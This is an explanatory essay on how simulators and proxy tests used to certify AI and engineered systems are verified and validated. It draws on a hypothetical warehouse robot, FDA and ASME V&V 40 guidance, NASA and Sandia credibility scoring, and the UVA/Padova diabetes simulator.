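# Validating the simulators and proxy tests used to certify AI systems

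## What a simulation-based certificate claims

Developers, buyers and regulators often judge an AI system by tests done outside the setting where it will work. A driving program may cover most of its test kilometres in a simulator, a program or artificial environment that stands in for real conditions. A language model may answer written questions about laboratory work instead of doing that work. These questions are a proxy test, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Developers and regulators use such substitutes when the real test would take too long, cost too much or hurt someone. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows simulation for scenarios that live testing cannot create because of scale, safety or the limits of the test.

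A certificate based on simulated tests assumes that the stand-in and the real thing would give nearly the same answer, which the simulated tests alone cannot show. Validation assesses how close the answers are for a stated use. Most of its vocabulary comes from people who used computer models to help vouch for weapons, aircraft and nuclear waste stores, and most of the arguments about validation predate the AI systems it now applies to.

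### The warehouse robot

A hypothetical company wants to sell a robot that picks goods out of bins. The robot is the system under test, meaning the system whose performance someone has to certify. The buyer wants 95% confidence that it succeeds in at least 90% of picks under stated conditions (a fixed catalogue of goods and the warehouse's own bins, lighting and pace). The conditions, threshold and confidence level together make up the success criterion. Real trials break goods and hold up the line, so the company runs 10,000 picks in a simulator, and the simulated robot succeeds in 9,100.

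The observed rate of 91% is an estimate from 10,000 runs, and luck may have pushed it above the true rate. To allow for this, the company calculates a lower confidence bound. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 / 10,000, or about 0.0029. The company multiplies this by 1.645, the factor for one-sided 95% confidence, and subtracts the product from 0.91. The resulting bound is 90.5%, half a percentage point above the threshold. If the runs are independent, a bound calculated this way exceeds the true rate only about one time in twenty.

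The certificate's bound applies to the success rate in the simulator, which is the rate the company would see if it ran the same program forever. It implies nothing about the robot in the warehouse until someone has compared the simulator with the real robot. An unrealistic simulator in which every gripper holds every parcel would have produced a better bound, because all 10,000 runs would have succeeded.

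The company also can't promise 90% if the simulator overstates the success rate by more than about half a percentage point. More runs would increase this margin only slightly. A million runs at the same success rate would raise the bound to 90.95%, but no number of runs would raise it above 91%. If the simulator overstates the rate by more than one point, the company can't promise 90% however many runs it does.

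### Five sources of error

The gap between the simulated 91% and the robot's real success rate can come from five places.

| Source of error | How it might arise in the warehouse | What shrinks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | By luck, the 10,000 runs contained few awkward picks | More runs |
| Coding or numerical error | The time steps are too coarse to register a brief slip of the gripper | Checking the code and the calculations |
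| Wrong settings | The friction value for a new plastic film is too high | Measuring the film |
| Wrong structure | The simulator treats soft bags as rigid blocks | Comparison with real picks, then better physics |
| Test conditions that differ from those of use | Simulated bins are half full; real ones overflow before holidays | Records of what the warehouse really handles |

The gap splits exactly into five parts if we imagine repairing the simulation one fault at a time. The first repair lets the program run forever, the second replaces it with a flawless program for the same equations, the third corrects the settings, the fourth corrects the physics, and the fifth swaps the test conditions for the conditions of use. Each repair changes the success rate, and the five changes add up to the whole gap. Another order of repairs would give somewhat different amounts because the faults interact.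 The changes can also offset each other. If the friction value adds three points to the success rate and the rigid bags take three away, the simulator matches the real robot's success rate despite both errors.

More runs reduce only the sampling error, and the company needs four times as many runs to halve it. DoD likewise states in its manual that more samples reduce statistical uncertainty but not systematic uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors. Engineers who model airflow use a coarser division. *Uncertainty Quantification*, a page by one such group at Virginia Tech, lists uncertain inputs, numerical approximation and the form of the model, and gives a separate remedy for each.

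Errors in a model's structure are the hardest to detect using the model itself. Shaw, Luckring and colleagues write in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation* that engineers commonly underestimate these errors, and that the coupling between subsystems is a dominant part of the total uncertainty in complex systems. For a picking robot, for example, the company may have good models of the camera, the arm and the gripper, but no model of how a slightly blurred image leads to a slightly crooked grasp, which then fails on a soft bag.

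### Verification, validation, calibration, accreditation

DoD (2024) defines verification as determining that a model accurately represents the developer's description and specifications, and validation as determining the degree to which it accurately represents the real world for its specific intended use. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) illustrates the difference with a program meant to add two numbers. The verifier checks that the program adds them, and the validator checks that the sum is correct. This example is a little loose, since most programmers would call a wrong sum a bug. The warehouse example is clearer. If the specification makes grip depend on friction times pressure, code that multiplies the two correctly passes verification. Validation requires checking whether film-wrapped parcels behave that way, which can't be determined by reading the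 code.

Calibration is the adjustment of a simulator's settings until its results fit a set of measurements. It is useful, but people easily mistake it for validation. If the programmers tune the friction value until the simulator reproduces last month's real picks, that match is a result of the tuning and is no evidence that the simulator will predict next month's picks. DoD's manual therefore forbids testers to validate a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it.

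Accreditation is an authority's formal acceptance of a simulator for a particular purpose. In operational testing, DoD gives that power to the test agency and requires a plan at the start stating how much uncertainty in the results is acceptable.

Specialists disagree about whether validation includes judging if a model is good enough. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, treats validation as a yes-or-no question of whether the model meets its specified performance requirements. Shaw and colleagues hold that validation only quantifies the difference between model and experiment, and that judging whether the model is good enough is a separate act. The second usage is safer for certificates. "The simulator reads two points high on film-wrapped goods" is a finding that a hostile expert could check. Whether two points matter depends on the threshold and on who pays for the dropped parcels,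 and a technician reporting the measurement should not decide that without saying so.

### Variability and lack of knowledge

Goods lie differently in the bin at every pick, and further study won't change that. Engineers call this variation aleatory uncertainty. The friction of a new plastic film has a definite value, but nobody at the company has measured it. Engineers call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty. As Shaw and colleagues explain, learning more reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and the two kinds need different mathematics. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) presents a method that accounts for both kinds when estimating the total uncertainty of a prediction.

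An analyst who treats an unknown but fixed condition as if it varied between runs can get a falsely reassuring success rate. Suppose the film is either slippery or rough, and the robot would succeed in 85% of picks with slippery film and 97% with rough. The programmers do not know which it is, so they randomize it, using each value in half the simulated runs. The result is 91%, the figure on the certificate. But the real robot will consistently succeed in either 85% or 97% of picks, and with slippery film it fails the criterion by a wide margin. The report should have given both figures, and somebody should have measured the film.

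If the warehouse receives half its parcels in each film, 91% is the right answer. The simulation is the same in both cases, and how to interpret its result depends only on a fact about the warehouse. Shaw and colleagues note that in practice most uncertain settings combine variation and ignorance. They mention methods that carry the unknown part through the calculation as a range without probabilities, so that the analyst does not average over it.

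### Valid for which use

Suppose the simulator overstates the score of every gripper the company might fit by three points. An engineer can still use it to choose between two grippers, because the error doesn't change the difference between their scores. But an engineer who uses it to certify that a gripper reaches 90% would be misled, since a gripper that scores 91% in the simulator would score only 88% in the warehouse. Whether the simulator is valid therefore depends on its context of use, which is the exact question it is used to answer and the role that answer plays in a decision. Credibility is the degree of justified trust in the simulator for a particular context of use, and graded credibility frameworks require more evidence when the stakes are higher.

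DoD's manual warns that a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. It rules out accreditation until testers have finished verification and validation for the intended evaluation and region of operating conditions. A lack of live data may by itself prevent accreditation. DOT&E asks for a new accreditation for each new use, though earlier work may shorten the process. Rykiel adds that the modeller must validate again when the context changes, but the earlier validation still holds for the earlier context.

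Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that a model has to suit its target, user, method of use, surrounding circumstances and goal together. A simulator that gives good results when its makers run it may give bad ones when a customer leaves the settings at their defaults. Parker also distinguishes success in a single instance from reliability across a type of use, which requires that users be very likely to achieve their purpose whenever they use the model in that way. A certificate needs to show reliability because it covers picks that the robot has not yet made.

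### Whether anyone can validate a model

Some scientists have objected to the terms "verify" and "validate" themselves. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. Their examples came from groundwater and geochemical models, including work on the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. They thought the principle applied more generally, and said the same was no doubt true of many artificial intelligence models.

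They argue that verifying a statement means showing that it is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where every component is independently known to be correct. Parts of a computer program may qualify, but a model of a real place does not, because its inputs are incomplete, it averages away fine detail, and the measurements fed into it rest on assumptions of their own.

A modeller who concludes that the model is true because its output matches the observations commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A true model would produce this match, but other models could produce it too. Two errors in the model may also cancel without anyone being able to tell, as the friction value and the rigid bags did in the warehouse.

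Tuning makes the problem worse. Some hydrologists fitted their models to one half of the data and tested them on the other half. The test usually went badly, so they adjusted the model again, which made the second half part of the fit. Oreskes and colleagues called the outcome "forced empirical adequacy". A good match with past data also didn't guarantee accurate predictions. They cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists checked old predictions, and none of the models had predicted accurately. A model can still be confirmed, but only partially. Many and varied matches make it more probable that the model is sound, but never certain.

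Engineers mostly reply that they never claimed their models were true. For Rykiel, a validated model is one that is acceptable for its intended use, and a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict well enough to be acceptable. Parker goes further, arguing that it makes little sense to try to confirm a model, since modellers usually know from the outset that it is false because they simplified it on purpose. They can instead confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. In the warehouse, the hypothesis might be that the simulator's estimate is no more than half a point too high for this catalogue and these bins. Real picks can provide evidence for or against that hypothesis, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many picks there are and how well they represent future picks.

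This reply succeeds against the argument from logic. The buyer does not need a true simulator, and two errors that cancel do no harm while they keep cancelling. But to assume they will keep cancelling is to make a prediction, and on this Oreskes and colleagues are still right. When the supplier changes the film, the friction error changes but the error from the rigid bags does not, and the simulator loses the agreement that validated it. Parker counts evidence about how a model works inside alongside evidence from its output. The former gives some protection, because a company that knows why its simulator agrees with the robot has a better chance of noticing when the agreement will end.

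A second complaint is about the purpose itself. Oreskes and colleagues observed that the analysts at Sandia National Laboratories who appealed to adequacy had defined the purpose as compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. If analysts may also relax a performance criterion that the model cannot meet, somebody has to decide what is still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues praised the plainer claim of "engineering confidence" as honest, and expected the public to receive it quite differently from a claim that a model is verified.

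The obvious protection is to have someone other than the modeller define the purpose, in terms of real outcomes, before the first run. The buyer did this by asking for 90% of picks to succeed in the warehouse. But separating the roles creates another problem. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for a purpose can fail as a standard when the people who generate data are not the people who use them. Wallis discusses data, not simulators, but a firm that sells one simulator to warehouses, farms and hospitals seems to be in a similar position. It cannot say what the simulator is adequate for, so each buyer has to find out.

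## Deciding how much validation a decision needs

A buyer who has to find out what a simulator is adequate for must also decide how much validation to do. Every comparison with reality requires real trials, which the simulator was supposed to save. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a procedure for making this decision. The standard covers computer models of medical devices such as hip implants, and device manufacturers and regulators helped write it. Its principle is that a model should get more verification and validation the more harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong result from it.

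### From the question to the credibility goals

The analyst begins with the question of interest, the specific question or decision that the model will help settle. It has to be narrow and about the device, not the model. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Pathmanathan (2024) presented guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40, and gave "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. A usable question is whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loads.

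The analyst next defines the context of use by writing down what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the same question. In Pathmanathan's example, the manufacturer combines simulated predictions with physical fatigue tests.

The analyst then assesses model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. Model risk has two components. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to all other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong, from inconveniencing a patient to seriously injuring or killing them.

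Model risk determines the credibility goals. V&V 40 has thirteen credibility factors, which cover the code, the numerical accuracy, the model's assumptions and inputs, the real tests the model is compared with, and how closely those tests resemble the intended use. For each factor, the analyst lists increasingly rigorous levels of work and chooses one. For the number of physical samples, Pathmanathan's levels are one sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. A team with a high-risk model would aim for a statistically relevant number.

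FDA's version has nine steps, and their order gives some protection against wishful thinking. Before collecting any evidence, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence would be enough if the results came out as expected. FDA recommends that the manufacturer show it the plan at that point. After the study, the manufacturer makes the argument again with the actual results. The protection is only partial because a manufacturer that misses its goals may still argue that the results are adequate.

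V&V 40 does not convert "medium risk" into a number of tests or a tolerable error. Pathmanathan puts the specific level of credibility a submission needs outside the guidance's scope. Two competent teams could therefore set different goals for the same model, and the manufacturer, who usually sets them, gains from setting them low. The main benefit of the procedure is that the manufacturer has to write down its grades and reasons, so a reviewer can dispute them.

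### One simulator, two decisions

The warehouse company could use its simulator early to choose among twelve gripper designs, or late to replace the real trials the buyer would otherwise demand.

| | Screening designs | Replacing real trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question of interest | Which three of the twelve grippers should we build? | Does the robot succeed in at least 90% of picks in this warehouse? |
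| Context of use | The simulator ranks the designs; real trials test the three winners | The 10,000 simulated picks are the only evidence |
| Influence | High for the shortlist, none for the certificate | High |
| Consequence of a wrong answer | A wasted prototype and some weeks of delay | Broken goods, a stalled line and a broken contract |
| Credibility goal | The simulator puts grippers in roughly the right order | The simulator overstates success by no more than half a percentage point |

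For screening, the company can simulate a few grippers it has already built and check whether the simulator ranks them as the real trials did. This requires no new real picks. If the simulator ranks a bad gripper highly, the real trials will reveal the error, but if it ranks a good one poorly, the gripper won't be built and the error will go unnoticed. The company might occasionally build a low-ranked gripper to check for such errors.

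Replacing the real trials takes far more validation. The simulated picks left a margin of half a point above the threshold. If the company compares the overall success rates of the simulated and real robots, and the real robot also scores exactly 91%, it would need about 8,900 real picks to reduce the sampling error in that score to half a point at one-sided 95% confidence. Yet it could certify the robot with about 2,250 real picks and no simulator, because a score of 91% on that many picks puts the lower confidence bound just above 90%.

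So it makes no sense to validate the simulator this way for a single certificate with so thin a margin. The work is worthwhile if the company can reuse the comparison for the next software version or the next warehouse, but it must then show that the discrepancy has stayed the same. Comparing matched picks one by one, with the same parcel in the same position, can also reduce the number of picks needed. If a robot scored 97% in the simulator, it would be several points above the threshold, and a much cruder comparison would be enough. The amount of validation a decision needs therefore depends on the distance between the result and the threshold as well as on the stakes. Pathmanathan includes that distance among the points to consider after the study, but a rough estimate of it would also help in planning.

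### Scoring the work behind a model

NASA wrote its modelling standard, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a program called Crater to estimate the damage a piece of foam had done to the shuttle's heat shield, but Crater was based on tests with fragments hundreds of times smaller.

Under the current issue of the standard, from March 2024, assessors score a simulation on two sets of factors, one for its development and one for its current use. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) lists them. The development factors are the origin of the data, verification, validation, technical review and process management. The use factors are how closely the use resembles past uses (the factor Crater would have failed), where the input data came from, whether the analysts carried the uncertainty in the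 inputs through to the result, and how sensitive the result is to those inputs. Assessors also score technical review and process management again for use. Each factor has a target and a score from 0 to 4.

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano describe a similar scheme in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007). It comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for US nuclear weapons. The scheme has six elements: the fidelity of the geometry, the fidelity of the physics, code verification, solution verification, validation, and the treatment of uncertainty. The levels run from 0, where the team relies mainly on judgement, to 3, where the work is thorough and independent reviewers have examined it. NASA's assessors spend more effort than Sandia's on documents, data histories and the model's present use, and less on its technical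 content.

Both schemes grade how complete and rigorous the work on a simulator is, but neither estimates the simulator's error. One team might have compared its warehouse simulator with thousands of real picks and established that it overstates success by four points. That team deserves a high score for validation, but its simulator is useless for certifying a 90% success rate unless somebody corrects the result. Another team that has never compared its simulator with anything scores 0, although by luck its simulator may be exactly right. The buyer still needs an error figure from the team, and the score indicates how much reason there is to believe it.

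Averaging the scores makes matters worse because it can hide a low one. A simulator that scores 4 on four factors and 0 on validation averages 3.2. The levels are also only ranks, so nobody knows whether the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 3 to 4. Oberkampf and colleagues recommended reporting the lowest and highest scores along with any average. NASA sets a separate target for each factor, which avoids the problem as long as nobody adds the scores up.

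Following a procedure correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Santandrea and colleagues describe two parallel studies of steel beams in a fire. In one, laboratories ran a standard physical test, and in the other, analysts simulated the same test. The simulated results varied more, and in about 13% of cases they were less conservative than the physical ones. All the participants had followed the regulations and technical standards, so a certifier would have had to accept either kind of result. Accreditation rules limit measurement error in test laboratories, but the analysts had no equivalent limits.

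A regulator may also set no credibility goals. The Swedish institute RISE certifies scaffolding by loading a section 8 metres high until it fails, checking that a simulation agrees within 10%, and then extending the simulation to 24 metres. The European standards give the calculation a central role but set no quality requirements for the model, although rules for approving automated vehicles do set some. Santandrea and colleagues report that researchers who tried Sandia's maturity model on this case had trouble formulating adequate requirements without support from the regulations. A maturity model provides the scale, but someone with authority over the decision has to set the required level.

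### Faults that nobody would notice

Engineers who build safety-critical software also rely on programs they can't fully check, such as compilers and automatic test tools. They have a separate procedure for these, called tool qualification, which starts from the possibility that a fault in the tool goes unnoticed.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, explains how to decide how much validation a software tool needs. The engineer first considers whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If it could, the engineer judges how likely somebody is to prevent or catch the malfunction. The two answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. At level 1, the tool needs no qualification. At level 3, where nobody is likely to notice the malfunction, the engineer has to justify trust in the tool, for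 instance by testing it against its requirements or showing that its makers developed it under a safety standard.

In aviation, DO-330 sorts tools into five levels, with level 1 the strictest. A tool that writes code for the most critical flight software belongs at level 1 because its mistakes would end up in the aircraft's software. One that only checks such code can at worst miss an error, so it belongs at level 5, but it moves up to level 4 if the developers use its result to justify skipping another check. V&V 40's model influence rests on a similar idea, that a result needs more support when people drop other evidence because of it.

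Suppose the warehouse company's scoring program counts a pick as a success whenever the gripper closes, even if the parcel then falls. An engineer who watched a recording of every run would notice, so the fault would matter little. With 10,000 runs and no recordings, the fault could inflate the certified success rate for years. Tool qualification is designed for such cases. It helps much less when the simulator treats soft bags as rigid blocks, because the software is not malfunctioning. Tool qualification therefore supports verification but leaves most of validation still to be done.

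### The FDA's version for AI

FDA's guidance on device simulations applies to models built on physics or known mechanisms and leaves out standalone machine-learning models. For drugs and biological products such as vaccines, the agency took up AI in January 2025, in a draft. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is meant for companies that use AI to produce evidence on a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, or office work that has no effect on patients or on the reliability of a study. FDA recommends seven steps:

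1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the AI model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any deviations from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

FDA works through the first three steps with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. Model influence is high because the model's output alone would determine who goes home. The consequence of an error is also high, because a participant wrongly classified as low-risk might have the reaction far from proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

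Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check that it holds the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample from each batch, which lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium. The sampling doesn't lower the consequence, because FDA wants companies to judge that without regard to how they use the model.

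Only these first three steps draw on V&V 40, as FDA acknowledges in a footnote. The fourth step largely replaces questions about equations with questions about data. The company describes the data used to train and tune the model, then tests the model on independent data, for example from another clinical trial or health system. It reports performance with confidence intervals and explains how well the test data match the conditions of use. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. Some machine-learning specialists call the tuning stage "validation", but FDA declines to use the word that way. In simulation terms, tuning is closer to calibration.

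FDA lists five options for when the evidence falls short at the seventh step. The company can add other kinds of evidence so that less depends on the model, do more rigorous checks or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the context of use. The warehouse company has the same options, so it could run some real picks alongside the simulated ones, or offer a certificate only for rigid boxes.

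In this guidance, FDA judges AI as a tool for producing evidence about a drug, so the AI's role is closer to the simulator's than to the warehouse robot's. When a developer uses one language model to grade another's answers, FDA's steps fit the grader well but apply to the model being tested only indirectly, through the tests that inform the decision.

The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not bind anyone. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still describes it as a draft and reports that the agency's drug centre has experience with more than 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* shows no final version among its entries from 12 January to 20 October 2026, though it does include a final international guideline on model-informed drug development, M15, dated 3 June. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance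 on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that artificial intelligence is one of 14 topics on the drug centre's agenda of 85 planned guidances.

Staff changes make the timing hard to predict. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre's named contact on the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

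FDA's device centre is considering a related scheme for generative AI. In a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, it grades risk by how independently the device acts and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the proposed evidence as a combination of benchmark tests and clinical confirmation, in amounts that depend on the device's use and risk. A benchmark is a proxy test, and clinical confirmation would show whether it can be trusted for that device.

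### The diabetes simulator

In January 2008 FDA accepted a computer simulator in place of animal trials for programs that control insulin pumps. Developers had expected to need those trials before FDA would let them test a program on people. The simulator, known as UVA/Padova, came from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and have to supply it themselves. Too little insulin lets blood glucose rise, and too much can drive it low enough to cause a seizure or death. In an "artificial pancreas", a sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a control program calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it.

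*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton, Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes the simulator, which has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each patient is a set of values for the same equations. The equations describe how glucose from a meal enters the blood, how injected insulin reaches the blood, and how insulin reduces the liver's glucose output and helps tissues absorb glucose. The values differ between patients, so the same dose affects them differently. Separate parts of the program simulate the sensor's errors and the pump's delivery.

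The equations were based on unusually detailed measurements of 204 people without diabetes. Researchers had given them a meal containing chemical tracers to track glucose from the gut separately from glucose made by the liver. To represent type 1 patients, the developers had to remove the body's own insulin production from the model and adjust other values. They therefore had to partly assume how much these patients differ from one another, and check that assumption against data from people with the disease.

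The developers compared the virtual population mainly with three sets of real data. The first was the spread of correction factors in real patients (how far one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose). The second was glucose traces from children in trials by DirecNet, a US research network. The third was traces from adults in Virginia whose glucose researchers had deliberately lowered under supervision. The developers wanted to know whether the virtual population covered the range of real behaviour, which is a looser test than predicting one particular patient's glucose.

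The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical testing of insulin control programs. The early version simulated single meals. It didn't reproduce how a person's response to insulin changes over a day, and its treatment of low glucose, the most dangerous region, was incomplete. In 2013 the developers revised how it modeled insulin's action at low glucose and added glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. Visentin and colleagues (2014) then compared the revised version with 96 traces from 24 patients and reported a good match. A version published in 2018 extended the simulation from one meal to a whole day.

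Even at the start, the developers treated success in the simulator as a reason to begin testing on people. Simulation can rule out control programs that are not worth trying on real patients, but a program that succeeds on virtual patients may still fail in a hospital. The first human trials began in 2008 with a program that its designers had tested only in simulation. Kovatchev, Cobelli, Renard and colleagues (2010) studied 20 adults under observation in hospitals in Virginia, Padova and Montpellier. The patients had 23 episodes of low glucose at night with their usual pump treatment and 5 with the automated system.

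Wider use needed much more evidence from people. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) ran a six-month randomized trial with 168 participants. They tested Control-IQ, a later system whose program grew out of the Virginia work. Participants using the automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%. The FDA authorized the system that December, almost twelve years after accepting the simulator.

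FDA has since moved to allow such substitutes more widely. In September 2026 it issued a rule that replaces many references to "animal" studies in its drug regulations with "nonclinical" studies, a term that includes computer modelling. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless FDA receives significant adverse comments. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), a draft guidance from March allows companies to submit results from a method they haven't formally validated, if it suits the question and other evidence supports it. FDA also cautions that using a method in one review doesn't mean it has approved the method for general use.

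### Why the diabetes simulator was acceptable

The simulator had to replace an animal trial, which is a modest standard. A few dogs or pigs can't represent the differences between a small child and a grown man with diabetes, and the 300 virtual patients were at least meant to. The simulator also wasn't the last safeguard, because a dangerous control program that passed would next have been tested on a small group of volunteers, with staff measuring their glucose and ready to intervene. In V&V 40's terms, the consequence of a wrong dose was high, but the simulator had limited influence on whether patients would eventually use the system. Developers of AI systems often use a simulated or written test much closer to release, sometimes with no supervised trial before the public uses the system. Where such a trial is possible, adding one would do more to justify using a weak proxy test than refining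 the test would.

The FDA was also independent of the developers and could refuse permission for the human trials. Many AI developers themselves choose the test, run it and decide what result is good enough.

Other conditions are harder to copy. The simulator and the patient produce the same quantity, blood glucose, so anyone with a blood sample can check the prediction. Physiologists had also spent decades measuring the processes that determine it. A language model's score on written questions about laboratory work measures something different from success in the lab, and nobody has equations that link the two. Robots and automated vehicles come closer to meeting these conditions, since the physics of grasping and braking is at least partly known and a failure such as dropping a parcel is the same event in simulation and in reality.

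The control program's limited input also helped. It received a glucose reading every few minutes and a few facts such as meal size, and returned a dose. The developers only had to make those few numbers realistic, because the program could not react to anything else about the virtual patient. A robot with a camera can react to the shine on a plastic bag, and a language model can react to the wording of an instruction or a hint that its user is artificial. For these systems, any detail the simulator gets wrong may change the behaviour under test, and the designers can't list in advance which details matter.

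## Checking the simulator and the scoring code

A company compares its simulator with reality to learn which details the simulator gets wrong, but the comparison is hard to interpret if the program has bugs, gives different answers on different days or miscounts its own results. If the simulated robot succeeds in 91% of picks and the real one in 88%, the gap could come from errors in the simulated physics or from a scoring script that counts dropped parcels as successes. Engineers who don't check the script could spend months adjusting friction values to compensate for a scoring error. Checking the program first requires no real picks, and most of the checks take little effort.

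### Problems with known answers

Code verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result. Shaw and colleagues count both among the foundations of confidence in a model.

To verify the code, engineers give the program a problem whose exact answer they can work out on paper. Suppose the gripper drops a parcel, which falls freely for 0.3 seconds. Gravity accelerates it at 9.81 metres per second squared, so it falls ½ × 9.81 × 0.3² metres, or 44.1 cm. A simulator advances in time steps. At each step, a simple simulator moves the parcel by its speed at the start of the step times the step's length. Because the parcel speeds up during the step, this moves it slightly too little.

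| Time step | Computed fall | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 ms | 41.2 cm | 2.9 cm |
| 10 ms | 42.7 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 5 ms | 43.4 cm | 0.7 cm |

Halving the step halves the error, as expected for this method. With a more refined "second-order" method, halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. If the error shrinks more slowly than expected, the code probably has a bug. But shrinking the step doesn't reveal every bug. If a programmer had typed 9.18 instead of 9.81, the computed fall would still settle on 41.3 cm as the step shrank, and only comparing it with the known answer would reveal the mistake.

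Picking involves contact, and few contact problems have an exact solution. In *CENIC*, Kurtz and Castro (2025) present a new method for simulating contact and test it with a ball that loses no energy when it bounces. After 10 seconds and 11 bounces, the ball should still have all the energy it started with, so any loss is numerical error. As they shortened the time steps, the error shrank at the first-order rate in their simpler version and at the second-order rate in their refined version.

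Kurtz and Castro also describe a fault that shorter time steps do not fix. In several robot simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface because of an approximation that makes the contact equations easier to solve. Kurtz and Castro are promoting a rival method, but *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a comparison of the main contact models, also found that some common approximations severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

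### Shrinking the time step

Nobody can work out the right answer for 10,000 picks on paper. The warehouse company can instead simulate the same picks with shorter and shorter steps and watch the number of successes. Suppose it gets these results:

| Time step | Successes in 10,000 picks |
| --- | --- |
| 4 ms | 9,240 |
| 2 ms | 9,150 |
| 1 ms | 9,110 |
| 0.5 ms | 9,100 |

The last halving of the time step changes the success rate by 0.1 percentage points. The remaining error is probably no bigger than that, and the certificate's half-point margin covers it. If the company had stopped at 4 ms, it would have reported 92.4%, with a lower confidence bound of 92.0%. Most of that margin would have come from slips too brief for the simulator to detect, and extra runs would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

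The parcels have to start in the same positions for every row of the table. If the company drew new positions for each row, luck alone would typically change the count by about 40, which would hide the smaller changes. The engineers should also count how many individual picks changed their outcome, because a net loss of ten successes could mean that 60 picks went from success to failure and 50 went the other way. The success rate would then be stable, but the simulator would not reliably predict whether any particular pick succeeds.

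A company that certifies grasping should also plot the contact forces, because an object's position can look accurate while the forces on it are unstable. Kurtz and Castro simulated a gripper holding a small peg as it slid down and hit the ground, an impact that the grip should survive. With a standard method that adjusts its own time step, the peg's position looked accurate for a while, but the contact forces were noisy and unstable throughout, and the simulated gripper eventually dropped the peg when it should have held on.

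### Running the same test twice

The simulator should generate the random variation between picks from a recorded starting number, called a seed, so that an engineer can replay any pick exactly. If a failure doesn't recur on replay, nobody can find out what caused it.

Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose makers care more about smooth play than exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested an older version of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They set up six encounters between cars and pedestrians at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times with identical instructions. They wanted positions to agree within 1 cm, since a larger spread could turn a near miss into a collision. In the worst case, where a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a road user's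 position reached 59 cm.

The large deviations in position occurred after collisions that involved a car and when other programs kept the computer's processors more than about 75% busy. When Chance and colleagues excluded both conditions, every test met the tolerance, though one only narrowly, at 9.8 mm. The engine's settings for more repeatable behaviour had made no significant difference in earlier trials. A company that runs hundreds of simulations at once to save time could easily keep its processors that busy without noticing.

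Rare deviations are the hardest to catch. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by about 10 cm. At that rate, an engineer who repeats a test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no deviation. Chance and colleagues reported the maximum spread because an average would have hidden the three bad runs.

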